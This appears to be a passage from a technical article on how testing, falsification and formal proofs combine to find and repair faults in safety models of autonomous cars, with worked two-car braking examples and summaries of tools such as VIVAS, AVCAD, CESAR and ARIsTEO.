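Python stores most fractions approximately, so it calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. Strauss and Mitsch treat Python's numbers as exact in their translation proof. Rounding errors are usually harmless, but two cars that start at exactly the safe distance can come to rest touching, and an error in the last digit could then turn a permitted stop into a reported collision. Strauss and Mitsch suggest storing numbers as intervals, as in Mitsch and Platzer's monitors. A collision is then certain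 only if the whole interval for the gap between the cars is negative.

Motion can also break the chain. The small language has no differential equations, so the tester has to replace them with formulas such as

x₁ + v₁t + ½a₁t².

With constant acceleration, this gives exactly the same position as the differential equation, but only until the car stops. In the crash above, the lead car is moving at 1 m/s after three seconds. If the program applied the formula for another full second at −8 m/s², the lead car would end up 3 m further back, as if it had reversed. The model doesn't allow negative speeds, so the program has to end that cycle after 0.125 s, when the car stops. A simulator that approximates the motion in small steps, as Euler's method does, may reach states that the model can't.

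A test failure in a hand-written controller cannot be carried back to the formal model until someone proves that the controller refines the model. For example, someone who assumed refinement without proving it would wrongly conclude from the crash caused by the 50 m threshold that the RSS model is unsafe.

### Three demonstrations

Strauss and Mitsch illustrate three uses of testing alongside a formal model. In one, the follower has a faulty controller, and the tester makes the follower accelerate as hard as possible whenever the controller's rules allow. A ModelPlex monitor derived from the RSS model raises an alarm when the follower accelerates for one time step too many. Braking at that point would have prevented the crash that follows. The alarm also shows which condition of the model the controller broke, so the engineer knows where to look in the code.

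Another use is to find faults in a model that nobody has proved safe. If the cars collide and the monitor has raised no alarm, the model permits the collision. A model with the 50 m threshold would produce this result, because a monitor derived from it would accept every step. The engineer then has to study the sequence of actions that led to the crash.

The monitor printed in the article inherits the missing minus sign in the limit on the lead car's braking. As printed, it would raise an alarm whenever a moving lead car braked after the follower had come too close, even though the lead car is allowed to brake.

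The last demonstration is about choosing parameters after the proofs are complete. Two cars drive towards each other, accelerate while they are far enough apart, and then brake. Strauss and Mitsch simulated reaction times of 1 s and 6 s and found that the cars stopped much further apart with the longer one. With the limits from the running example and both cars at 25 m/s, the safe distance grows from 234 m for a reaction time of 1 s to 714 m for 6 s. Both settings are safe in the model, but an engineer can simulate them to see how cautious the cars would be in practice.

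These examples illustrate the method, but Strauss and Mitsch don't measure how many faults it finds or how long it takes. They chose the test situations by hand. They note that finding less obvious faults would need an extensive search, and they propose adding falsification tools.

### Letting a search make the free choices

Hall and Mitsch proposed such a combination in *Counterexamples in Cyber-Physical Systems Theorem Proving* (2024). The engineer turns the model's free choices into inputs for a falsification tool instead of settling them in advance.

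Their poster, *Counterexamples in CPS Theorem Proving*, gives a very small example:

[x := A ∪ x := B] x = B.

This formula is true only if x equals B whichever branch the program takes. If A and B differ, the formula is false and a proof attempt will fail, but may not show why. Hall and Mitsch replace the choice of branch with an input that can be 0 or 1, and the falsification tool FalStar searches for a value that makes the formula false. The input 0 is a counterexample because the program then sets x to A.

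They propose to treat repetition, free assignments and the duration of motion in the same way. For the two cars, the inputs would include both accelerations and the duration of each cycle, so a run of five cycles would have 15 numbers to choose. The smallest gap could be the robustness value. The tool would also have to choose values that pass the model's tests. If it let the lead car brake at 9 m/s², for example, the resulting crash would be outside the model and would not refute its safety claim.

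This could prevent a lot of wasted proof work. Hall and Mitsch describe proof attempts as alternating between advancing the proof and correcting mistakes in the model, and a concrete crash is much easier to understand than an inequality that the prover can't establish. They present no experiments, so it isn't known how well the search works on larger models.

A simulator for hybrid programs could support the same way of working. *Formal Simulation and Visualisation of Hybrid Programs* (2024) describes one called Lince and proposes connecting it to KeYmaera X. Engineers would simulate a program first and then prove its properties. The connection would need a translation between the two tools' languages, which the paper leaves to future work.

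### Replaying a crash from an independent simulator

Most driving software runs in simulators such as CARLA, which weren't derived from a hybrid program. A crash there doesn't automatically carry over to a formal model, but an engineer can check whether the model allows that run. The engineer should use the recording of the failed run, because a new run may turn out differently.

1. **Translate the recording into the model's variables.** The two-car model treats the cars as points, so x₁ should be the follower's front bumper and x₂ the lead car's rear bumper. If the simulator records the centres of two cars that are each 4.5 m long, the engineer has to subtract 4.5 m from the distance between them.
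2. **Check the initial state.** The gap must be at least the safe distance, and the speeds and limits must meet the theorem's other conditions.
3. **Check each control action.** Each car's acceleration must be one that the model allows at the current gap and speeds. The simulator can usually supply the lead car's acceleration too.
4. **Check each motion step.** The new positions and speeds must follow from the old ones and the chosen accelerations, and no cycle may last longer than ρ.

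If every check passes exactly, the recording is a run of the model. If the safety theorem has been proved, no run of the model contains a collision. A recording of a collision must therefore fail at least one check, unless a numerical or translation error hides the failure.

| First check to fail | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Both cars at 25 m/s, only 70 m apart | The test began outside the theorem's conditions |
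| Follower's action | It accelerates at a gap of 75 m when RSS requires 115.1 m | The controller is faulty |
| Lead car's action | It brakes at 9 m/s² | The model's assumption about the lead car doesn't hold in this test |
| Motion | The follower commands braking at 4 m/s² but slows by only 3 m/s in one second | The brakes are weaker than the model assumes, or the simulator's physics is wrong |
| None | The cars collide but every check passes | An unproved model is faulty; with a proved one, there is a numerical or translation error |

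The engineer should start with the first failure, because later ones may only be consequences of it. In the crash with the 50 m threshold, the follower wrongly accelerates after one second and again after two. Braking at 4 m/s² could still have prevented a collision at the first of these decisions, but not at the second.

Translation errors can change the diagnosis. If the simulator records 80 m between the centres of the two cars, the gap between them is 75.5 m. The initial state then fails the check at 25 m/s, but it would pass if the engineer forgot to subtract the 4.5 m.

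As on a real car, the motion check needs a tolerance, and errors within it can add up over a run. Suppose it accepts a speed error of up to 0.1 m/s in each one-second step. Brakes that deliver 3.9 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² would pass every time, but the follower would need 93.5 m to stop from 27 m/s instead of 91.1 m. In the worst case, a follower at exactly the safe distance would crash without failing any check. The engineer can detect this by also calculating the whole run from its initial state and comparing the final positions.

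### Generating scenarios with a model checker

A model checker automatically searches a model's possible runs for one that breaks a requirement. Some teams use model checkers to generate tests for a simulator, then translate the results back to the model. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta tested four AI driving systems this way in the CARLA simulator (*System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*).

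The abstract model has three cars on a three-lane highway and advances in one-second steps. The car under test stays in the middle lane and drives at up to 5 m/s, because the AI systems have the same speed limit. The other two cars can accelerate, brake and change lanes, but collisions are not possible in the model.

The team divided the area around the car under test into a grid of nine cells. A scenario specifies which cells the other two cars should occupy at one moment and which they should reach later. To generate a run of the scenario, the team gives the model checker the claim that this sequence can never happen. The counterexample is a run in which it does happen, and VIVAS converts that run into instructions for the other cars in CARLA.

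The team selected 144 of the 4,096 possible scenarios of this kind and ran each in four kinds of weather and with three starting positions, for 1,728 runs per driving system. VIVAS then converted the recorded positions back into grid cells and checked whether each run met the requirement and whether the intended scenario had occurred.

| | Requirement met | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| Intended scenario occurred | The test passes | The test reveals a relevant failure |
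| Intended scenario did not occur | A good run in an unexpected situation | A failure in an unexpected situation |

Without this second check, a tester might count a scenario as covered when it never took place. In the results below, a crash is relevant if the scenario went as intended and the tested car hit a car in front.

| Driving system | Runs that followed the scenario (of 1,728) | Scenarios reproduced at least once (of 144) | Crashes into a car in front | Scenarios with a relevant crash |
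|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 816 | 90 | 253 | 32 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 610 | 86 | 228 | 24 |
| TCP | 235 | 64 | 19 | 1 |
| LAV | 231 | 35 | 222 | 5 |

Even with InterFuser, fewer than half of the runs followed the intended scenario, and about two thirds of its crashes happened in the other runs. TCP had few crashes partly because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane, and it often failed to reach its destination.

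In one relevant crash, on a rainy night, a car from the left moved in front of InterFuser, and another then cut in from the right at close range. InterFuser kept its throttle on while the second car entered its lane, and braked only after the collision. The same scenario caused no crash in the other three weather conditions. Goyal and colleagues exclude rear-end collisions caused by other cars, but they don't calculate whether InterFuser could have avoided this crash.

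Much of the mismatch between the planned and simulated runs came from the abstract model. It limits braking to 4.6 m/s² and acceleration to 5.6 m/s², values the team estimated roughly from the literature. Some cars in CARLA braked at up to 15 m/s² and accelerated at up to 12 m/s². The tested cars also varied their speed by about 1 m/s, while cruising speed is constant in the model. As a result, the other cars often failed to reach the intended grid cells.

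These differences limit what a crash can show about the model. VIVAS doesn't require its model of the tested car to include everything the real software might do, and no refinement proof connects the two. The abstract model also assumes that collisions don't happen, so none of its runs can correspond to a crash in CARLA. The crash shows a problem in the tested system or the simulation, while a departure from the planned scenario can show where the abstract model is too crude.

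### Models extracted from code

A hand-written model can become outdated as soon as developers change the software. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, by König, Heinzemann and colleagues, describes a tool that avoids this by automatically extracting a model from the C++ code of a highway planner. Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing the planner. Comments in the code mark which variables correspond to quantities in the traffic model, such as the car's own speed.

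The traffic model has a three-lane road and a configurable number of other cars. Once a second, each car can pick a whole-number acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s², and it can start or abandon a lane change. The team excluded situations in which the tested car could not avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². This keeps the model checker from reporting crashes that the planner could not prevent.

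If the model checker finds a violation, the tool converts it into a standard scenario format and engineers replay it in a simulator with the actual software. The failure passes from the model to the simulator, the opposite direction to Strauss and Mitsch's method. If the planner fails in the same way, the engineers know the fault is not just a product of the extraction. If it doesn't, they have to look for a difference between the extracted model and the software.

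König and colleagues found two safety-relevant faults in intermediate versions of the planner. The company's code is confidential, so they reproduced both in a simpler planner, corrected them there, and used the model checker to prove the corrected model safe. The tool can't yet trace a counterexample back to the responsible lines of C++.

### One description for testing and proof

Translation errors are less of a problem if the testing tool and the proof tool start from the same scenario description. *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) presents a toolchain, AVCAD, that works this way. An engineer describes the road, the cars, the traffic rules and the possible starting states once. AVCAD passes this description to both the falsification tool S-TaLiRo and dReach, which checks exhaustively whether any run can reach an unsafe state.

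In one scenario, a car turns right from a side road at a T-junction. The first crash the team found resulted from a flaw in the scenario, which let the other car accelerate freely and hit the tested car from behind. After the team excluded such behaviour, S-TaLiRo found a crash in which the tested car pulled out in front of an accelerating vehicle because its own rule for entering the road was faulty. Once the team had corrected the rule, dReach took about nine minutes to prove the scenario safe, even with some uncertainty about the other car's position and motion.

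S-TaLiRo and dReach suit different stages of the work. In a motorway-merging scenario, S-TaLiRo revealed a faulty controller within 8 seconds, while dReach took more than five hours to report a problem. In a third scenario, the team adjusted the controller and ran 10,000 more S-TaLiRo tests without finding a crash, though this does not prove that a crash is impossible.

A safe verdict from dReach is definite for the model, but an unsafe verdict means only that a slightly disturbed version of the system could reach a slightly enlarged set of unsafe states. The team set the disturbance size to 0.1 in the T-junction scenario. With a similar setting, dReach could report the two cars in the running example as unsafe at exactly the RSS distance, because they can stop with no gap between them. An engineer would have to check whether the reported run breaks the original requirement.

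Using one description also means that both tools share its mistakes. If it leaves out something that matters on the road, neither tool will detect the omission. AVCAD replaces the car's path planner with a neural network that approximates it, because dReach can't handle the original optimisation problem. Both tools can therefore give the same result even when it doesn't hold for the actual planner.

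## Repairing the model after a counterexample

Once engineers have traced a crash to the formal model, they have to change the model and show that the new version is safe. They can tighten the control rule, narrow the permitted starting states, widen a bound on braking or some other disturbance, or replace the equations of motion. These repairs differ in how much new proof work they need and in how much they restrict the car.

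### Four repairs and their costs

The table applies each repair to the running example, with both cars at 25 m/s.

| Repair | Example | What to prove again | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the control rule | Replace the fixed 50 m threshold with the RSS distance | Each cycle preserves the invariant, and some action is always available | No free driving at gaps between 50 and 78.1 m |
| Narrow the starting states | Require a starting gap of 39.1 m instead of allowing any gap | The new starting conditions imply the invariant | No guarantee if the cars start 30 m apart |
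| Widen a bound | Let the lead car brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | Nothing, if the theorem already holds for every value of the bound | Safe distance grows to 82.4 m |
| Replace the motion equations | Let the follower's braking build up over 0.4 s | A new invariant and every step that involves the follower's motion | Safe distance grows to 83.4 m |

Tightening the control rule or narrowing the starting states only removes runs from the model, so any safety theorem already proved remains true. But a model with a counterexample never had a valid proof of the property it violates, so the engineer still has to find an invariant for the new version.

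An engineer can also remove too many permitted actions from the model. Suppose the new rule allows free driving only above the RSS distance but still allows the proper response only below 50 m. At 25 m/s and a gap of 60 m, the follower has no permitted action. The run ends there, and the theorem doesn't cover anything that happens afterwards. The engineer therefore also has to prove that an action is always available.

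Restricting the model's starting states helps only if the failure begins with a bad start. With the 50 m threshold, a larger starting gap only delays the crash, because the lead car can hold its speed while the follower accelerates towards it. Under the RSS rule, by contrast, a follower that starts 30 m behind the lead car brakes immediately but still needs another 9.1 m to avoid a crash. Excluding the starting states that violate the invariant fixes this, and the proof that each cycle preserves the invariant stays the same.

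New equations of motion need the most proof work, but they can reduce the distance the follower needs. If braking builds up evenly over 0.4 s, the engineer could keep the old equations and add 0.4 s to the reaction time. The model would then treat the follower as still accelerating while the brakes build up, so the follower would need 94.5 m. Modelling the build-up exactly reduces this to 83.4 m.

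### Brakes that deliver only 3 m/s²

Suppose a recording shows that the follower braked at only 3 m/s², although the model assumed at least 4 m/s². The simplest repair is to put 3 m/s² into the safe-distance formula. This requires no new proof and raises the safe distance at 25 m/s from 78.1 to 108.4 m. Engineers still have to update the runtime monitor and repeat any neural-network check that used the old figure.

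The extra 30 m also reduces how much traffic the road can carry. If every car kept this distance, a lane at 25 m/s could carry at most about 830 cars an hour instead of 1,150, ignoring car length. Limiting the follower's acceleration to 0.5 m/s² would reduce the distance to 94.6 m, but the car would take longer to get up to speed.

The alternative is to narrow the operational design domain. At speeds up to 20.2 m/s (73 km/h), two cars driving at the same speed need a gap of no more than the original 78.1 m, even with the weaker brakes. The formula still has to use the new braking figure, because the old one would allow a gap of about 57 m at 20.2 m/s, which is too short.

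If the brakes are weak only on wet roads, the manufacturer could exclude wet roads and keep the 78.1 m rule elsewhere. The follower would then have to stop when rain starts, on a road that is already wet. So it needs the longer distance before the road gets wet, or the manufacturer needs a separate argument that the stop is safe.

### Widening bounds until they contain the data

One recording rarely shows how far a bound should move. Reachset conformance is a condition for choosing bounds from many recordings. A model meets it if, at every moment, the set of values the model can reach contains every value the real system can reach from the same start and with the same inputs:

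reachable set of the real system at time k ⊆ reachable set of the model at time k.

Engineers can't observe everything a real system might do, so they check only that the model's reachable set contains each recorded measurement. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes a simple method that enlarges the bounds step by step until the set contains every measurement.

Suppose the follower brakes from 27 m/s and its software requests 4 m/s². The model allows the actual braking to differ from the request by up to α at any moment, so after t seconds the speed can be anywhere in the range

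27 − 4t ± αt.

Without error, the speeds after 1, 2 and 3 seconds would be 23, 19 and 15 m/s. The table lists three invented recordings and, for each, the smallest α that makes the range contain all the measurements.

| Recording | Speed after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.2 m/s | 19.6 m/s | 15.9 m/s | 0.3 m/s² |
| B | 22.9 m/s | 18.8 m/s | 14.7 m/s | 0.1 m/s² |
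| C | 24.0 m/s | 21.0 m/s | 18.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s² |

With recordings A and B, α is 0.3 m/s². The follower might then brake at only 3.7 m/s², so the safe distance is 85.5 m. Recording C raises α to 1.0 m/s² and the safe distance to 108.4 m. Engineers look for the smallest α that covers all the data, because a larger one would make the follower keep an unnecessarily long distance.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied this to a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h, with the brake cold, warm, wet or previously corroded. They set the bounds using six of the recordings, and the resulting model also contained the other two.

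The team then doubled a gain in the software that controls brake pressure. In a new recording, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. To make the model allow this recording, the team widened the bound on the pressure response by about a third and nearly tripled the bound on the torque error. They kept the equations and didn't need the original recordings to update the model.

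How much of the old uncertainty to keep depends on what has changed. If the brake is the same and engineers have more data, the new bounds should contain the old ones. If the brake has changed, the bounds can gradually shrink where the new data allows. If nobody has tested the changed brake yet, engineers can add a margin based on experience, but they have no statistical guarantee until they collect new data.

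Lützow and colleagues also proved that conformant models of separate components combine into a conformant model of the whole system. A manufacturer that changes the brake pads could therefore update the friction model and keep the hydraulic one. The combined model is usually more conservative than one fitted to the whole brake.

Reachset conformance compares values one moment at a time. Suppose a model assumes that a car brakes at a constant rate between 3 and 5 m/s² during each run. From 27 m/s, the car can slow to 22 to 24 m/s after one second and 17 to 21 m/s after two. A recording of 24 m/s followed by 17 m/s lies within both ranges, but no single run of the model produces it, because the car would have to brake at 3 m/s² and then at 7 m/s².

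*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) also calculates bounds for trace conformance, a stricter condition that requires the model to be able to reproduce each recording as a whole. Reachset conformance is enough to carry over a claim that the car never enters an unsafe state. Claims about the order of events generally need trace conformance, which usually requires wider bounds.

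### Why the next recording may not fit

A model that contains every recording so far may not contain the next one. Under certain conditions, the average probability that it will is at least

1 − (number of fitted bounds) / (number of recordings + 1).

With one bound and three recordings, the formula gives only 75%. Engineers would need 99 recordings to reach 99%. For the brake test bench, with six bounds and six recordings, the formula gives 14%. Lützow and colleagues say a useful guarantee would need many more tests, under more varied conditions and with different brake commands.

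The formula also requires the recordings and the future run to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A hundred stops on dry roads therefore give no guarantee for the first stop on ice. As in random testing, failures from a falsification search don't count towards the total. Engineers can still widen the bounds to include these failures, because widening them cannot reduce the share of ordinary runs that the model contains.

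### Changing a model and its proof together

If a repair changes the equations, engineers may have to redo much of the proof. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, propose changing the model and its proof in one operation. This operation, called a verification-preserving model update, takes a safety claim and its proof script and produces a new claim with its own proof script. Many of their updates first use data to revise the equations of motion, then derive a control rule from the new equations and the safety requirement.

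Engineers can prepare several models this way before the car drives. On the road, the car takes only actions that every remaining model allows, and it drops a model when the observed motion contradicts it. Suppose the follower brakes at exactly 4 m/s² in one model and exactly 3 m/s² in another. With both cars at 25 m/s and a gap of 90 m, only the first model allows the follower to accelerate, so the follower has to brake. If its speed falls to 21 m/s after one second, it drops the second model and can follow the first model's less cautious rule from then on.

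One version of the method favours actions that help rule out models, because the car has more freedom when fewer models remain. The guarantee depends on having an accurate model in the set. If the follower's speed falls to 21.5 m/s, neither model is accurate, so the guarantee does not apply. A car that rules out the weak-brake model on a dry road may also need it again when it rains.

### Deriving a new control rule

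Engineers often know which actions a car can take and how it moves, but not exactly when each action is safe. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that works this out from a partial model. The engineer leaves blanks for the permitted starting states and for the condition on each action, and the tool fills them in.

In their main example, a train at position p and speed v must stop before position e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and up to T seconds can pass between decisions. The tool finds that the train may start if

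e − p > v² / (2B)

and may accelerate if

e − p > vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B).

Braking is always allowed. The second condition is the RSS distance for a stationary obstacle, except that the train must stop short of the obstacle. With the follower's values, a vehicle at 25 m/s may accelerate only if it is more than 117.1 m from the obstacle. If the engineer lowers the braking rate to 3 m/s², this distance increases to 147.5 m.

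The tool finds these conditions by treating the problem as a game in which the controller must keep the train safe whatever its surroundings do. It first looks for states from which one action, such as braking, keeps the train safe forever. It then allows any other action that is certain to leave the train in such a state at the next decision. If no single action is enough, the tool can consider a limited number of switches between actions.

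The tool solved all eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X proved every solution safe. In six cases, the team also showed that no safe rule would allow more actions. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to games with an opponent, such as another car that can brake or accelerate, and to goals such as reaching a destination. In 2026 the group's GPT-5 system designed control envelopes for some problems with more complicated motion.

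These tools can save engineers much of the work of repairing a control rule. They can't check whether the braking rate in the partial model is right, so a wrong figure leads to a rule that is provably safe in the model but unsafe on the road.

### Learned models that look for failures

Some falsification tools also use counterexamples to correct a model, but they use the model to find failures faster. A detailed simulation can be slow, so these tools learn a fast approximation of it, called a surrogate, and search the surrogate for failures. They then run each suspected failure in the full simulator. If the failure doesn't occur there, the tool adds the run to its data and improves the surrogate.

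In the two-car example with a 50 m starting gap, the smallest gap during the run is 35.0 m when the lead car brakes at 3 m/s² and 11.0 m when it brakes at 4 m/s². A straight line through these two results is a very crude surrogate for the simulation, and it predicts a crash at 4.5 m/s². In the full simulation, the cars stay at least 2.3 m apart at that braking rate, so the predicted crash is spurious. A new line through the results at 4 and 4.5 m/s² predicts a crash at 4.75 m/s², which also occurs in the full simulation.

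*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool from the falsification competition that implements this loop. On five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than the established tool S-TaLiRo and took 31% less time to find them. On an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day, ARIsTEO needed four hours on average to find each violation, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours.

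Newer tools learn more detailed surrogates. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) train a neural network to predict how a system's state changes, convert the network into ordinary formulas, and calculate the input most likely to cause a failure. They tested the method on a magnet that a neural network keeps suspended at a chosen height. For one requirement, the method found a failure in all ten trials, using three full simulations on average. When each tool could choose its own input shapes, random testing needed 39 simulations, while ARIsTEO needed 133 and found a failure in half of its trials.

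*Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification* (Kötz and Åkesson, 2026) extended the method to systems that switch between modes, including the five chasing cars. The table compares its results with those from the 2024 competition, showing the number of successful trials and, in brackets, the average number of full simulations.

| Chasing-cars requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | Learned hybrid model |
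|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between cars 4 and 5 never exceeds 40 | 10 of 10 (16) | 10 of 10 (11) | 5 of 5 (6) |
| Requirement on how one gap affects another | 10 of 10 (37) | 10 of 10 (29) | 5 of 5 (11) |
| Gap between cars 4 and 5 keeps returning to at least 8 for 5 s | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| All four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 s | 6 of 10 (397) | 9 of 10 (610) | 1 of 5 (19) |

The new method was limited to 20 simulations per trial, compared with 1,500 in the competition, which may explain its poor results on the last two requirements. On the first requirement, an easy one, it needed more simulations than FReaK, which also learns a surrogate and needed only three. These counts leave out the time spent training the surrogates, so reducing the number of simulations helps most when the full simulation is slow.

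A model repaired for use in a proof has to include everything the real car might do, whereas a surrogate only has to be accurate enough to suggest good tests. If a surrogate wrongly predicts a crash, the tester wastes one simulation, and if it misses a crash, the search may fail to find it. Average accuracy isn't enough for a proof, because the model could still leave out a run that ends in a crash.

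### Testing the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can test whether a bound is wrong before an accidental failure reveals it. Schwammberger and colleagues propose using proofs to choose simulation tests, and using the results to challenge the assumptions behind the proofs. They suggest testing at the limits of those assumptions and of the permitted starting states. For the repaired follower, one such test would start both cars at 25 m/s, 108.4 m apart, with a reaction time of one second and the lead car braking at 8 m/s². Others would check whether hot, worn or wet brakes still deliver 3 m/s².

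Schwammberger and colleagues call this corroborative verification and validation. They use "corroborate" in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, in which a claim is corroborated when it has survived a serious attempt to refute it. This is a higher standard than the everyday sense, in which two results corroborate each other if they agree. An emergency stop on a wet downhill road is a serious test of the assumption about the brakes, whereas a hundred gentle stops agree with the assumption but hardly test it.

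The team also recommends testing situations in which separately proved properties might conflict. A following car that keeps a gap of 108.4 m may be safer behind the lead car but unable to merge into busy traffic. The paper sets out a plan for combining the methods but doesn't measure how many wrong assumptions the plan would find.

### Repairs that fit only one failure

It is easy to repair a model so that it handles the recorded crash and little else. For example, raising the 50 m threshold to 76 m prevents the earlier crash from an 80 m starting gap, because the follower then brakes after one second, when the gap is 75 m.

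If the cars start 82 m apart, however, the gap after one second is 77 m, and the follower accelerates again and hits the stationary lead car at 63 km/h. The fault is that the threshold ignores both cars' speeds, which no fixed number can correct. Engineers therefore have to find the general cause of a failure before they choose a repair.

Requiring a proof would have exposed this bad repair, because no invariant can prove the 76 m rule safe. But a proof would not expose a badly chosen bound. If engineers set the follower's braking to exactly 3 m/s² because of one recording, the theorem holds, yet the next car may manage only 2.8 m/s². The engineers need to find out whether the cause was water, heat, wear or an error in the simulator, and then measure how large its effect can be.

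Engineers should also keep every past failure as a regression test and repeat it after each change. A repair can make some of these tests easier to pass. Suppose a follower with weak brakes crashed after starting 78.1 m behind the lead car. Under the new 108.4 m rule, it brakes immediately from the same start and stops 13.0 m behind the lead car. This test doesn't check whether 108.4 m is enough, so the engineers should add one that starts at 108.4 m, where the rule still lets the follower accelerate before braking.

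Scenarios that nobody used to design the repair can show whether the repair works more widely. They should differ from the old ones in ways that matter, such as speed, slope and road surface. The retrained highway network shows why this is necessary. It passed 1,000 runs with a braking lead car, a situation it had practised in training, but still violated the safety formula in thousands of input regions. If a new scenario reveals another failure and engineers use it to change the model again, that scenario becomes a regression test, and they need other scenarios to check the next version.
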